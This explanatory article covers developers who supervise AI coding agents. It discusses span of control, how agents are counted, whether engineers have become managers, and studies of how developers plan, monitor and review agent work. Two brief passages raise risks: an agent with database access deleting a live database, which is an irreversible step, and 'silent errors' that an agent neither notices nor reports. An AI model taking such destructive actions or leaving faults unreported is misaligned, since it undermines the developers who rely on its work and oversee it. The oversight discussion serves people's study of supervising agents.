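# Developers as managers of AI agents, and how many agents one person can supervise

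## Coding agents, supervision and span of control

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task by itself over many steps. It reads a project's files, changes them, runs commands and checks the output, and continues until it finishes or something stops it. Earlier AI tools completed a line of code or answered a question in a chat window, and the programmer did the rest by hand. With a coding agent, the programmer describes a change and comes back later to look at the result. Programmers then spend much of the working day handing out tasks, answering the agents' questions and judging their work. That sounds much like a manager's job, and many engineers and software companies now say that every engineer is a manager.

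A person who starts an agent is free to start others while it works, which raises an old question from management research about how many subordinates one manager can direct. *Span of control* is the number of subordinates who report directly to one manager. Writers on organisation have argued over its proper size since at least the 1930s, when V. A. Graicunas worked out how fast a manager's relationships multiply with each new subordinate. Here the term also covers the number of agents one person directs.

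### One task, from brief to merge

On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code, a bug report appears as an "issue" in a project's list of open problems. A developer can assign the issue to GitHub's own agent, Copilot, much as she would assign it to a colleague. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent marks the issue with an eyes emoji and creates a branch, a separate line of the code where changes don't affect the main version. It opens a draft pull request, a proposal to merge that branch into the main version, with the changed lines shown for others to read. This begins a session, one continuous piece of work by one coding agent that a person started and directs.

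The text of the issue serves as the agent's instructions. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* explains that, by default, the agent has access only to the context in the one repository (the project's store of code) that the developer chose for the task. Something the team agreed in a meeting therefore reaches the agent only if somebody wrote it down, either in the issue or in the repository's files of standing instructions.

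Once briefed, Copilot works unattended in its own temporary environment, where it explores the code, edits it and runs the automated tests. GitHub cuts every session off at 59 minutes and advises developers to break longer jobs into smaller ones. The developer could follow the whole run in the logs, but then she would save little time by delegating the job.

Many runs stop partway because the agent needs something from the developer. *Agent view*, a manual from the AI company Anthropic, describes a screen for handling these interruptions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The screen lists the developer's background sessions and places those that need her near the top. Some are waiting for an answer to a question about the work, such as the manual's example, "double jump or wall climb?" Others are waiting for permission, for instance to run a command that the developer hasn't approved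 in advance. Both are cases of escalation, in which an agent or a subordinate passes up a problem that it cannot or may not settle alone. The developer can answer a question about the work from a small panel, but she has to open the session to respond to a permission prompt. A counter shows how long the session has been waiting.

An agent can only escalate a problem it has detected. A silent error is a fault in finished work that the agent neither noticed nor reported. It produces no question and no entry among the waiting sessions, so the tests or the reviewer must catch it. The session list is little help here, because a developer who works from it alone sees only a smaller model's one-line summary of the agent's output when a session ends its turn.

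When Copilot finishes, it posts a notice and requests the developer's review. She reads the changed lines and the test results. If something is wrong, she says so in a comment on the pull request, which starts the agent working again. If she is satisfied, she merges the branch, and other people then build on the change.

Researchers who study people working with robots distinguish two kinds of time in this cycle. *Interaction time* is the time a person must spend briefing, answering, correcting and reviewing an agent in each round. *Neglect time* is how long the agent can work acceptably without attention. They use both to estimate *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can keep usefully busy. Engineers call the whole arrangement *supervisory control*, a term that doesn't imply the operator is anyone's boss. The operator plans, instructs, monitors and corrects an automated system instead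 of doing the work by hand.

### What the developer hands over

Managers call this delegation, which means handing over a task and the authority to do it while remaining answerable for the result. In the bug example, the task is assigned in the issue, and the agent's authority is set by the permission settings, which determine which commands it may run without asking. The developer who approves the merge vouches for the result.

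In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating a job means assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the work. Their definition also transfers accountability to the delegate, which the ordinary definition does not. It is hard to see how a coding agent could be held accountable, since nobody can dismiss or sue it, so the ordinary definition is safer to use here.

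Tomašev and colleagues list ways in which tasks differ, and two of these matter a great deal for software. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, and reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. A bug fix on a branch does fairly well on both, since tests can check at least part of it and the developer can throw the branch away. An agent with access to the live customer database, however, could delete it. Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible step, and they want stricter controls on such steps.

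They also discuss span of control, asking how many agents a human expert can oversee reliably, without too much fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They say the answer depends on the goal and the field, on how much reliability is worth compared with cost, and on how capable the agents and their overseers are. If that is right, no single number of agents per person fits every case, and anybody who quotes one should say what the agents were doing.

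### Four agents or twenty-four

They should also say what they counted, because agents can delegate too. An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called *subagents*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can do this. In the sample request in OpenAI's *Subagents*, a developer asks Codex to check a pull request on six points, including security, bugs and maintainability. Codex starts one subagent for each point, waits for all six and combines their results into one answer. At most settings, Codex delegates only when the developer or an instruction file in the project calls for it. At the highest setting, Ultra, it can also start subagents without being asked.

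Suppose a developer has 4 sessions open and each session has started 5 subagents. How many agents is she supervising?

Suppose a developer is running 4 agent sessions, each with 5 subagents. She directs 4 agents, which she briefed and which report to her, but 24 are running, including the 20 subagents. If each session finishes before lunch and she starts another 4 in the afternoon, again with 5 subagents each, she will have started 48 agents by the evening. All three figures are accurate, although the largest is twelve times the smallest.

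The textbook span of control here is 4, because it counts only direct reports. A director with four team leaders, each in charge of five people, has a span of 4 and a department of 24. Claude Code's on-screen list also leaves out subagents, so the developer in the example would see four rows. Other figures in circulation are counted differently. Claude Code also offers "workflows", in which a script, usually written by the agent, starts and coordinates many subagents. According to Anthropic, one workflow run can have 16 agents working at once by default, or up to 256 if the user raises the limit, and 1,000 in total before it stops. A developer could start such a run with one sentence and truthfully say she had used a thousand agents that day. This is compatible with a colleague's claim that he can't keep up with more than four sessions, because she is counting subagents and he is counting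 only the sessions he supervises directly.

The number of agents reporting directly to a developer doesn't reliably measure her workload. In *layered supervision*, agents direct or check other agents so that the person deals only with the top layer, but work from lower layers can still reach her. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* sorts the company's tools by who does the coordinating. Subagents return their results to the conversation that started them, while background sessions that a developer dispatches report only to her. The same page describes a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which opens its own pull request. If she means to read them all, one session can leave her with up to 30 reviews. OpenAI notes that in Codex, a request for approval can also come from a subagent the developer isn't looking at, and she has to open that agent's thread if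 she wants to see what it was doing before she decides.

The count of 4 can therefore understate the work, while the count of 24 will usually overstate it. The advisory firm Gartner describes a similar problem one level up in *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight*, where a manager has eight employees who each use several agents, and the job is harder than a headcount of eight suggests. Gartner would replace span of control with a "span of complexity", which includes how many agents are operating, how autonomous they are and how closely their output bears on business risk. The idea is sensible, though Gartner gives no formula for it. For coding agents, a claim about numbers is usable if it gives the number of sessions one person directs, the number of agents running at once, and how much of the output the person read.

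### "Agent boss"

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), a study of office work, did much to popularize the management vocabulary. It introduced the "agent boss", a person who builds agents, delegates to them and manages them. Microsoft's announcement of the report, *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025), called this a new role for everyone. The report also proposed a "human-agent ratio", meaning how many agents a job needs and how many people it takes to guide them. Too few agents per person leaves capacity idle, while too many leaves people unable to exercise judgement over the work and exposes the business to risks it doesn't see. Microsoft gave no figure for the right ratio and said it would depend on the task.

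Microsoft modeled its prediction for other office work on programming, where AI had moved within three years from code completion to chat to agents. Virtualization Review's *2025 Work Index* (2025), a trade-press account from the day of the release, likewise said that managing agents had for some time clearly been the future of software development. The practice therefore spread from programming to other work, while the language of bosses and teams came to programmers partly from outside. Coding tools now use that language too. In Claude Code's agent teams feature, Anthropic calls one session the "team lead", and that session assigns tasks to "teammates".

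In the survey behind the "agent boss" slogan, only a minority of respondents expected managing agents to become part of their own or their team's work within five years. An outside firm surveyed 31,000 knowledge workers in 31 countries in February and March 2025. It classed as leaders those in middle and upper positions with some say over hiring, budgets or similar matters. Among leaders, 36% expected this change, compared with 21% of other employees. Slightly more leaders expected the work to include training agents (41%) or building multi-agent systems (42%). In addition, 28% of managers said their companies were considering hiring "AI workforce managers" to lead mixed teams of people and agents.

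Microsoft reports that the 36% of leaders who picked managing agents "expect" it, but the survey asked only which activities respondents "could see becoming part of" their job or their team's. Even with that looser wording, nearly two thirds of leaders did not pick it, although the report has a chapter headed "Every employee becomes an agent boss". The respondents were office workers of every kind, so the figures are weak evidence about programmers. Microsoft also sells agents, so it has an interest in predicting that employees will manage them.

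Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), published in May, doesn't update these shares. The same firm surveyed 20,000 people in 10 countries, all of whom already used AI at work, but the report doesn't repeat the question about managing agents and no longer mentions "agent boss" or the human-agent ratio. It does report that the number of active agents in Microsoft 365, the company's office software, rose fifteenfold within a year. This is yet another way of counting, since an agent is active if somebody used it on at least one day in a 28-day period or if it completed a single run by itself. The figure doesn't show how many agents any one person directs. The report also raises the question of who reviews the agents' performance, which is closer to the difficulty that developers report.

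People disagree about whether directing coding agents is management or some other kind of work that involves handing out tasks. They also disagree about how many agents one person can supervise, with some saying a few and others saying dozens. Part of that gap comes from different ways of counting, but developers who count only the sessions they direct themselves still give very different numbers.

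## The case that engineers have become managers

Many of the people who call agent work management have managed people themselves and say they recognize the job. In *We Are All Managers Now*, Jon Cairns (2026) recalls becoming an engineering manager at Intellum, a company that makes training software. He went from spending nearly all his time on development to spending about a tenth of it, and had to learn to take satisfaction in what his team delivered. He thinks every engineer who works mainly through agents must now make the same change.

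*Every engineer a manager*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes retiring the term "individual contributor", which software companies use for an engineer who manages nobody. It argues that engineers now juggle parallel tasks, give feedback and answer for business results, all of which used to be managers' work. In *The supervisor class*, Mohith Shrivastava (2026) writes that developers increasingly spend their days managing teams of specialized agents.

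The reasoning behind these statements goes roughly like this:

1. A manager gets results through the work of others.
2. An engineer with coding agents gets results through the work of agents.
3. Both spend their days on the same tasks: splitting up work, giving context, explaining what a good result looks like, checking what comes back, and deciding what is worth doing at all.
4. So the craft of management applies to engineers with agents.

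The argument starts from ordinary management doctrine. Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, defined a manager's output as the output of their organization plus that of the neighboring organizations they influence. The venture capital firm a16z quotes this equation in praising his book *High Output Management*. Grove was thinking of organizations made of people, but his definition doesn't require that.

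Engineers who use agents increasingly work like managers. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study in which 82% of professional developers reported spending less time writing code. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), one developer describes giving an agent a task, going to meetings and coming back to "results to review". But some engineers do this more than others. The survey in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that almost all heavy users of agents delegate substantial coding. They also delegate much more of the decision-making than non-users, who would mostly hand over only small, well-defined jobs. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) preferred working alongside agents to delegating work completely.

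### Where the tasks match

Addy Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, makes the most detailed comparison of the two jobs. He wants every agent to start from a written brief that gives the intended outcome, the relevant part of the code, the constraints, what to leave alone and the checks the result must pass. He also sorts work by how much of it to hand over. Routine changes with a clear specification can go to the agent entirely, while changes to stored data or shared interfaces need checkpoints. Decisions about architecture or security stay with the engineer, who might still use an agent to explore the options.

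Osmani also tells agents to stop and report what is blocking them after 15 minutes without significant progress. He caps the number of agents running at once so that finished work doesn't pile up faster than he can review it, and he recommends deciding in advance under what conditions to abandon a feature. Managers of teams spread across several time zones would recognize most of these practices.

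Ethan Mollick, a business professor, explains why such skills should be useful. In *Management as AI superpower*, an essay from his newsletter One Useful Thing, he compares three quantities: the time *H* a person would need to do the job by hand, the probability *p* that the AI's result is good enough, and the time *T* needed to brief the AI, wait for it and check its work. Someone who tries the AI once, and does the job by hand if the result is bad, spends *T* + (1 − *p*)*H* on average. Delegating therefore saves time on average whenever *T* is less than *pH*.

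Mollick takes his numbers from an OpenAI study of professional work. Experts needed seven hours for an average task, and judges rated the AI's version at least as good as the expert's 72% of the time. On those figures, delegating is worthwhile if briefing, waiting and checking together take less than about five hours. A clear brief raises the chance of an acceptable result, and spotting bad work quickly reduces the time spent, and managers get practice at both. Mollick adds that documents used to delegate work, from film directors' shot lists to the Marines' five-paragraph orders, work remarkably well as instructions for an AI.

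### What managers report

LeadDev's *Demand for engineering managers is surging in the agentic coding era* (2026) quotes people who run engineering teams. Scott Breitenother, co-founder and chief executive of the agentic coding startup Kilo, says that each engineer "ends up being like a manager", only of agents instead of humans. Kilo has therefore hired only engineers who were previously engineering managers or senior peer mentors. He says they had to adjust to agents, but less than people who had never managed anyone.

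Vinay Perneti, vice-president of engineering at Augment Code, which makes coding agents, heard his engineers complain that "the model just doesn't get it". He asked them whether the model lacked the ability or they had given it too little context. He came away thinking that they needed the skills of a tech lead, the engineer who guides a team's technical work and has to judge how much to hand to whom. People who have been tech leads, he says, take to agentic coding much more naturally than others. (A tech lead may have no direct reports, and *Is coordinating a fleet of AI agents the same as managing a team of people?* prefers to compare the developer to a principal engineer, a senior technical role.)

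Vernon Richards manages quality-assurance engineers at Phrase, a translation-software company, and has told them that they now manage "robot" teams. He says the hard part is getting them to stop doing the work themselves and explain what they have long known but left unsaid, such as which tools a job needs and what a good result looks like.

A manager at a financial technology startup, who asked LeadDev not to name him, finds it natural to start something and return to it when it pings him. But he says agents have taken over part of his job. He used to spend thirty minutes to an hour explaining an unfamiliar system to an engineer who had to work on it. Recently an engineer in that situation showed the task to an agent, which gathered everything the engineer needed. The manager now has more people and manages each of them less. This complicates the argument that engineers have become managers,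 because giving context is one of the tasks that supposedly make them managers, and here an agent did it.

### Process in place of personal attention

Cate Huston's *What do managers even do now?* (2026) gives probably the most defensible version of the view. She leaves out the parts of management that have no obvious counterpart with agents, such as running one-to-one meetings. She thinks engineers need the habit of thinking one level up, which she sums up as "Not the bug, the bug class."

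Suppose an agent writes code that stores a meeting time without its time zone. The developer can correct the line, but she will probably have to correct another like it next week. Or she can add an automated test that rejects any time stored without a zone, and a standing instruction that the agent will read in every later session. Adding the test and instruction takes longer today, but they also apply to work she will never look at closely.

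Huston explains that managers pass on judgement through relationships, which build it one person at a time, and through process, which spreads it to many people at once. As a team grows, its manager can no longer discuss every decision, so she writes the team's standards into reviews, checklists and rules. Huston says scaling up agents has drawn on all the skills she once used to scale up teams. She also spends a lot of time on automated testing, which she never did before.

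Observation of developers supports Huston on this point. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on their own tasks and asked them to diagram how they supervised. Updating reusable guidance for later work, which is roughly what she recommends, came up often enough to become one of the seven stages in the resulting framework.

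### Objections from LessWrong

Several commenters on *Every engineer a manager* accept that engineers now delegate but resist the conclusion that this makes them managers. One, a developer building software for people who direct many agents, says the technical parts of management carry over, but guesses that they make up about 30% of the job of managing people and that the other 70% is completely different. His reason is that a company can start and stop agents at will, so it doesn't need to fit them into an organization chart.

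A defender of the essay replies that managing people was only ever a means to business results, and that engineers now pursue those results directly. The developer answers that many roles are responsible for business results, especially in small companies, but nobody calls them management. His argument is stronger, because if responsibility for results were enough to make someone a manager, a salesperson with a quota and no staff would be one too.

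Another commenter thinks the hard part is specifying the software, not what the essay identifies. Somebody has to find out what the business needs, including special cases that the people requesting the software never considered, and much of that knowledge exists only in employees' heads. In large companies, business analysts often do this work, and they may not manage anyone.

A third had managed both people and AI systems, though only briefly, and felt that the two were "more like the opposite of each other". His best guess was that time pressure explained the difference. Managers push developers to save time because developers are expensive, and the developers cut corners. Agents finish so quickly that nobody yet pushes them to save time, although he expects that to change once companies get used to the speed.

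### Makers' days and managers' days

The change in how engineers divide their day is one of the better arguments for the management view. In *Maker's Schedule, Manager's Schedule*, Paul Graham (2009), a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that managers work in one-hour slots and by default change tasks every hour, so a meeting takes up only one slot. Programmers and writers, whom he calls makers, want at least half a day at a stretch, because an hour is barely enough to get started. A single meeting can ruin a maker's afternoon by splitting it into two pieces, each too short for anything hard.

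Agents weaken the premise that programmers need long blocks of time to get started. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed coding agents closely, said in January 2026 that people who used to set aside two to four hours can now get something useful done in half an hour. Some of his acquaintances who had given up coding for management or parenthood have taken it up again. One developer who does most of his coding through Codex reports that his day is now split into intervals of five, ten and fifteen minutes, and that he finds the constant switching exhausting.

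Those intervals are far shorter than Graham's hourly slots, and a commenter on the LessWrong essay sees this as a difference between directing agents and managing. But managers don't keep to hourly slots either. For the research recounted in *The Manager's Job*, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg followed five chief executives for a week with a stopwatch. Half of their activities took less than nine minutes and only a tenth took more than an hour, according to the passages quoted in McGill's *In 1973, Managers Could Work 23 Minutes Without Distraction. And Today?* (2012). Five chief executives are a small and unusual sample, but a day split into ten-minute pieces is closer to theirs than to Graham's hourly schedule. In a remark that Willison shared in October 2025, Gergely Orosz, who writes about the software industry, suspects that parallel agents come naturally to senior engineers and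 tech leads at large companies because interruptions had already forced them to work in small chunks.

Developers still do the maker's work, however. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Reading an unfamiliar change closely takes the kind of unbroken attention that Graham wanted to protect, but agents keep interrupting with questions. One LessWrong commenter copes by keeping a single demanding task for himself and giving agents low-stakes jobs that he can leave for half an hour. He warns that days can fill up with tasks that are easy to delegate but not very important.

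### Whether the same tasks need the same skill

Mintzberg's research is also a reason to distrust lists of managerial tasks. Managers say that they plan, organize, coordinate and control, but he found that these words poorly describe what they do, which can include presenting a gold watch to a retiring employee. The stages that Park and colleagues derived from watching developers are planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand and updating reusable guidance. Most of these would fit a manager's job, but fixing by hand fits less well, because a manager who regularly redid her subordinates' work would not be delegating much.

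Even where the tasks match, success at them may not depend on the same skill. Suppose two people each write a brief for an agent that has to change how an online shop calculates sales tax. One has managed teams for years and states the goal, the limits and the definition of done. The other has never managed anyone but knows that refunds pass through an old module with its own tax rates, and she warns the agent about it. Both are giving context, so we can't use the argument to predict whose agent will do better, though in this case it would probably be the second person's.

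Mollick says that expertise in the subject improves instructions, corrections and checking, so his formula favors experts as much as managers. His main evidence doesn't separate expertise from management skill either. He gave a class at the University of Pennsylvania, mostly working professionals on an executive MBA, four days to create a startup with AI tools. Few had ever coded, yet he judged that they got about ten times as far as earlier students had in a semester, and he credits their practice at defining and judging work. But the earlier students had no AI, so the comparison mostly shows what the tools added. The doctors and managers in the class also knew their own fields, which could have helped them too.

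Engineers who have managed people tend to be technically senior too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Willison (2025), in *Vibe engineering*, calls directing agents "a very weird form of management" and says that experience of managing people helps. He lists it as one of twelve useful practices and abilities, along with automated testing, version control and code review, and notes that almost all of them are already characteristic of senior engineers. Cairns was a lead engineer before he was a manager, so if he does well with agents, either experience could be the reason.

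*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) analyzed 6,819 accepted pull requests made with agents. It found higher merge success among a project's core developers than among peripheral ones, who tended to merge changes even when verification was incomplete. The study compared developers by their place in the project, so technical experience could explain the result at least as well as management skill. Separating the two explanations requires measuring management skill on its own, as some leadership experiments have begun to do.

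Most of the managers' testimony is about how easily people adapted, not the results they got. Cairns says that managing had prepared him to enjoy outcomes more than the process of writing code, though he is still "grieving slightly" over losing that process. Breitenother says that his hires had a smaller adjustment to make. Neither reports that former managers get better software from their agents, and Kilo would be a poor place to test this because it has hired no other engineers to compare them with.

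Several of these sources also have something to sell. Kilo and Augment Code are agentic coding companies, Shrivastava promotes Salesforce's products to developers, Osmani's essay ends with a notice for his book, and Huston's page advertises courses for engineering managers. Cairns, Richards and the anonymous manager work for companies in other lines of business, so their agreement counts for more. Still, managers have their own reasons to welcome the claim that their skills are in demand.

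Perneti at least compares people who have led with people who haven't, though only by impression. But he is also giving priority to recent graduates, whom he considers equally well suited to AI work because they are learning to build only with agents. He praises the graduates' creativity and values former tech leads for knowing how to run several agents in parallel, so he may want the two groups for different things. Still, he is hiring new graduates to work with agents even though most of them have never managed anyone.

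## The case that "manager" is the wrong description

Most people who object to the word "manager" agree that engineers now hand much of their coding to agents. They reject the conclusion others draw from the word, that engineers should learn to be managers. They instead compare the engineer to a principal engineer, a programmer working in a new language, or the operator of an automated system.

### The principal engineer

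One writer, who has led engineering teams for about 15 years, prefers to compare developers who supervise agents to principal and staff engineers, who guide the work of engineers who report to somebody else. He accepts the verb "manage", but he doesn't think that because engineers will manage agents, they need the skills of an engineering manager.

He argues that managing people is hard mostly for reasons other than coordination. The hard parts take years: helping people with their careers, motivating someone who has lost their drive, earning trust, and living with power over another person's livelihood. None of this applies to agents. Supervising them only involves setting scope and limits, reviewing the work, and holding to a technical direction. The best principal engineers he has worked with did much the same for engineers who didn't report to them.

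He thinks calling developers "managers" does harm. Companies rewrite training plans around "AI management", which he considers mostly a new label for skills engineers should be developing anyway. Engineers who never wanted to manage people may conclude that the profession has no place for them. He also warns against promoting or rating people by how many agents they run, which he finds about as useful as rating them by how many tokens they use (the units of text AI companies bill by).

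The warning about ratings is sound even if one rejects the rest of the argument. The developer with four sessions could truthfully report 4, 24 or 48 agents, and could raise any of those figures by starting agents that nobody needs. A human manager's headcount is harder to inflate because someone has to approve the salaries.

The comparison to a principal engineer is flawed too, though. In his description, principal engineers coordinate and *motivate* people who don't report to them. Much of that is persuasion, since a colleague with a different boss can refuse. A developer doesn't have to persuade an agent, and can stop it or discard its work at any moment. If the absence of motivation counts against "manager", it must also count against "principal engineer", though motivating people is a smaller part of that job. He seems untroubled by such flaws. He also compares the developer to a film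 director, admits where that comparison fails, and claims only that "manager" is worse.

### The programmer in a new language

The blog post *Management is the wrong analogy for LLM augmentation* is by someone who has managed people in software companies. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system inside a coding agent.) It argues that anyone who treats an agent like an employee will be frustrated, because the agent has no wish to succeed at its job and doesn't learn from working with them. Treating an employee like an agent would get a manager reported to human resources. Developers reword a request until the agent solves the problem their way and fill its rules files with capital letters and exclamation marks, which no decent manager would do to a person.

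The closest human comparison in the post is an overseas outsourcing agency, which works from a written specification and shares few of the client's assumptions. But the client still expects the agency's staff to improve over time and show initiative. The post therefore describes the agent as a tool, like a build script (the program that turns source code into a finished application) that doesn't always give the same result. Stating a problem precisely enough for a computer to produce the expected solution is already called programming.

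Programmers have moved to a higher level of abstraction before. A compiler translates human-readable code into machine instructions, and few programmers check the translation. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents: The Specification Is the Program* (Monperrus, 2026) takes the parallel with compilers furthest. Monperrus had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent, covering how a user starts the agent, how it must behave, and the loop in which it calls tools and observes the results. Claude Code built an agent from that text, and the new agent then used the same text to build a second one that also met the specification. Compiler writers do something similar when they compile a compiler with itself.

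The result is neat, but coding agents are a favorable case. Many public examples exist, so a specification can leave out a great deal and the model will fill it in sensibly. A specification for a particular company's billing system would have to spell out its special cases, because nobody has published them.

English also lacks some of what makes a programming language useful. *Skillware* (2026), a paper about reusable written instructions for agents, calls natural language a "programming medium" but says it doesn't have the grammar, static semantics or determinism of a formal language. Static semantics are the rules that let a tool reject a faulty program before it runs. Determinism means that a program does the same thing every time it gets the same input. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) also treats natural language as a programming interface, but it doesn't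 equate programming with ordinary conversation, since the developer still has to specify constraints, examples and the conditions for accepting the result.

Developers often encounter this lack of determinism. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* cites a study of livestreamed "vibe coding", in which people build software by prompting and pay little attention to the code. Some streamers sent the same prompt repeatedly, which the researchers compared to rolling dice. Doing that with a compiler would be pointless because the same input would produce the same output.

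One developer quoted by Park and colleagues makes a useful distinction between written guidance and hooks. An agent reads written guidance, weighs it against everything else and may stop following it without notice in a long session. A hook is ordinary code that the tool runs automatically at a fixed point, such as after every edit, so it "fires every time". Writing a hook is programming in the full sense, whereas writing "always run the tests" in an instruction file is programming only loosely and is closer to telling a colleague.

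### The operator of an automated system

Park and colleagues start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which he based largely on machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan divides the work into five stages:

1. Plan: understand the process and what the machine can do, then choose goals, limits and a strategy.
2. Teach: turn the plan into instructions the machine can carry out.
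3. Monitor: watch whether the work is going as intended.
4. Intervene: revise the instructions or take more direct control.
5. Learn: reflect on what happened, so as to plan better next time.

Two loops connect the stages. A short one runs from intervening back to teaching, and a longer one runs through learning to the next plan.

Sheridan's machines mostly followed the goals or instructions people gave them, whereas a coding agent has much more freedom in how it does the job. Park and colleagues watched their 19 developers work to find out whether his stages still fit. All had at least three years of professional or research experience, and each brought a task of about 40 minutes, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or moving a blog to a different database. They thought aloud while working, then drew their diagrams. The researchers built a first version of their framework from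 eight sessions and checked it against the other 11, which led them to drop one stage and add one loop.

| Stage | What the developer does | Closest part of Sheridan's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria in words the agent can act on directly | Plan, plus the first round of Teach |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and changes as it works | Monitor |
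| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | No separate stage |
| Review | Checks the finished work against what she wanted | Part of Monitor |
| Teach | Prompts the agent again to correct a problem found in review | The corrective part of Teach |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the work by hand | The direct-control part of Intervene |
| Update Assets | Records lessons in files or tools that guide later sessions | Learn |

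Developers repeat parts of this cycle several times. They revise the plan until they are satisfied, often with an agent criticizing the draft. While the agent runs, they alternate between monitoring and waiting, and if they see a fundamental problem, they stop the run and plan again. After review, they can teach the agent, which puts it back to work, or fix the problem by hand. Either way, they review the work again. Updating assets is optional and feeds into the next plan.

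Describing developers as managers explains least about waiting, fixing by hand and updating assets. A manager doesn't usually think of the week her staff spend working as waiting. A developer may wait only a few minutes at a time, and she has to decide many times a day what to do with those minutes. One participant used them to plan and brief the next piece of work, while another sometimes watched YouTube. Neglect time makes this waiting possible, and developers can start a second or third agent while they wait. A description of the job that leaves out waiting therefore explains little about how many agents one person can run.

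Participants fixed things by hand mostly because it was quicker than explaining. Some developers on Reddit also do it to keep their understanding of the code. One periodically rewrites a risky piece without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests this motive is common, since 51% said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. Managers often supervise specialists whose work they couldn't do themselves, but an operator who may have to take over must stay able to do the work, which is also why pilots practice flying without the autopilot.

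In Sheridan's account the supervisor learns from experience, and on a human team the employee learns too. An agent generally carries over to its next session only what a person or the tool itself has saved. One developer on Reddit therefore keeps a file of every mistake the agent makes, with a standing instruction for the agent to add to it. Cate Huston describes managers turning to written rules as their teams grow, but a developer needs them even with a single agent.

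The Reddit comments come from the second half of the study, in which Park and colleagues applied the seven stages to 102 discussion threads (12,912 comments) from May to August 2026. They found three strategies for keeping supervision manageable.

Some developers put most of their effort into the plan. One writes a "change contract" that lists the files the agent may edit, the expected behavior and what it must not touch. Others hand part of the supervision to agents, for instance by having models from different companies review each other's work, on the theory that they have different blind spots. One developer built a relay that passes messages between Claude and Codex, and freezes and alerts him if anything odd happens. A third strategy is to turn repeated corrections into something reusable. One developer, tired of writing the same review comments, built a tool that automatically checks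 for the problem before anyone can save the change to the project's history.

In the first 30 threads they coded, the researchers collected 366 excerpts about review and only 73 about monitoring. The gap suggests that many of these developers worry more about judging finished work than about watching the agent do it, though how often people mention an activity is a poor guide to how long they spend on it. The sample leans toward enthusiasts, since 70 of the 102 threads came from a forum for Claude Code users and the researchers picked the threads with the most discussion of supervision.

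The researchers also showed participants Sheridan's five stages before asking for the diagrams. They said participants needn't follow the scheme, but some resemblance was still likely, so the diagrams' differences from Sheridan are better evidence than their similarities. The study has no data on which strategies produce better software.

### How closely developers keep control

Delegating usually means leaving someone to do the work on their own, but experienced developers did little of that with agents in 2025. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* is based on 45-minute observations of 13 developers working with agents and a survey of another 99, both carried out between August and October. All 13 kept some control over how the agent wrote the code. Nine, working in areas they knew well, reviewed every change. Three, working in unfamiliar areas, didn't necessarily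 read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions closely and tested what it produced. The last one did the coding himself and used the agent to explain a system he didn't know.

Two of the 13 had plans of at least 70 steps, yet neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. Across the group, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. People would call a manager who gave an employee instructions two steps at a time a micromanager.

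The survey respondents said that on average they had to change the agent's code about half the time, and none thought agents were suitable for working completely by themselves. They still enjoyed the work, rating it 5.1 out of 6 compared with developing software without agents. Many used the agent to brainstorm or talk a problem through, which sounds more like working with a colleague than managing a subordinate. The researchers recruited respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, so most were probably enthusiasts. If anything, that makes their caution more telling, because enthusiasts should be the most willing to let agents work alone.

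Agents have improved a lot since then. The researchers expected developers to read fewer changes line by line but still need to supervise, and the studies from late 2026 broadly support this. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* compares what four prominent early adopters wrote in 2025 with a survey of practitioners in 2026. In 2025, agents had only supporting roles and people remained accountable for the result. Both were still basically true a year later, although agents had become much more involved. Developers mostly described "collaboration" with an agent as dividing the work into steps done by the person, by the agent, or by both together.

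*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed developers in August and September 2026. It found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 52% carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. About half gave agents a lot of autonomy in testing, and about a third did so in planning. These figures don't show how far control has loosened since 2025, because the earlier study required at least three years' professional experience and this one didn't.

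The same survey may help explain why people disagree about the word "manager". Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2%. Two engineers with the same tasks can therefore work quite differently. One may brief an agent and leave it to work, while the other approves every edit. The first will probably think "manager" fits and the second will probably find it odd, and both may be right about their own jobs.

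Few developers seem to feel that they have changed occupations. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Of 331 answers, 45% described familiar work done faster, and 12% described new work such as directing agents or building systems for them. Because the question was about new abilities, far more than 12% may direct agents every day, but most respondents didn't think to mention it.

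### How much of the dispute is about words

Defenders of the word "manager" can reasonably reply that a tech lead manages too, and that nobody claims agents need career talks. Osmani treats the two roles as one when he writes that the skills of a strong "tech lead or manager" carry over to agents, and Huston left one-to-one meetings out of her version of the argument. Vinay Perneti of Augment Code told LeadDev that even seasoned leaders have never managed this kind of entity before.

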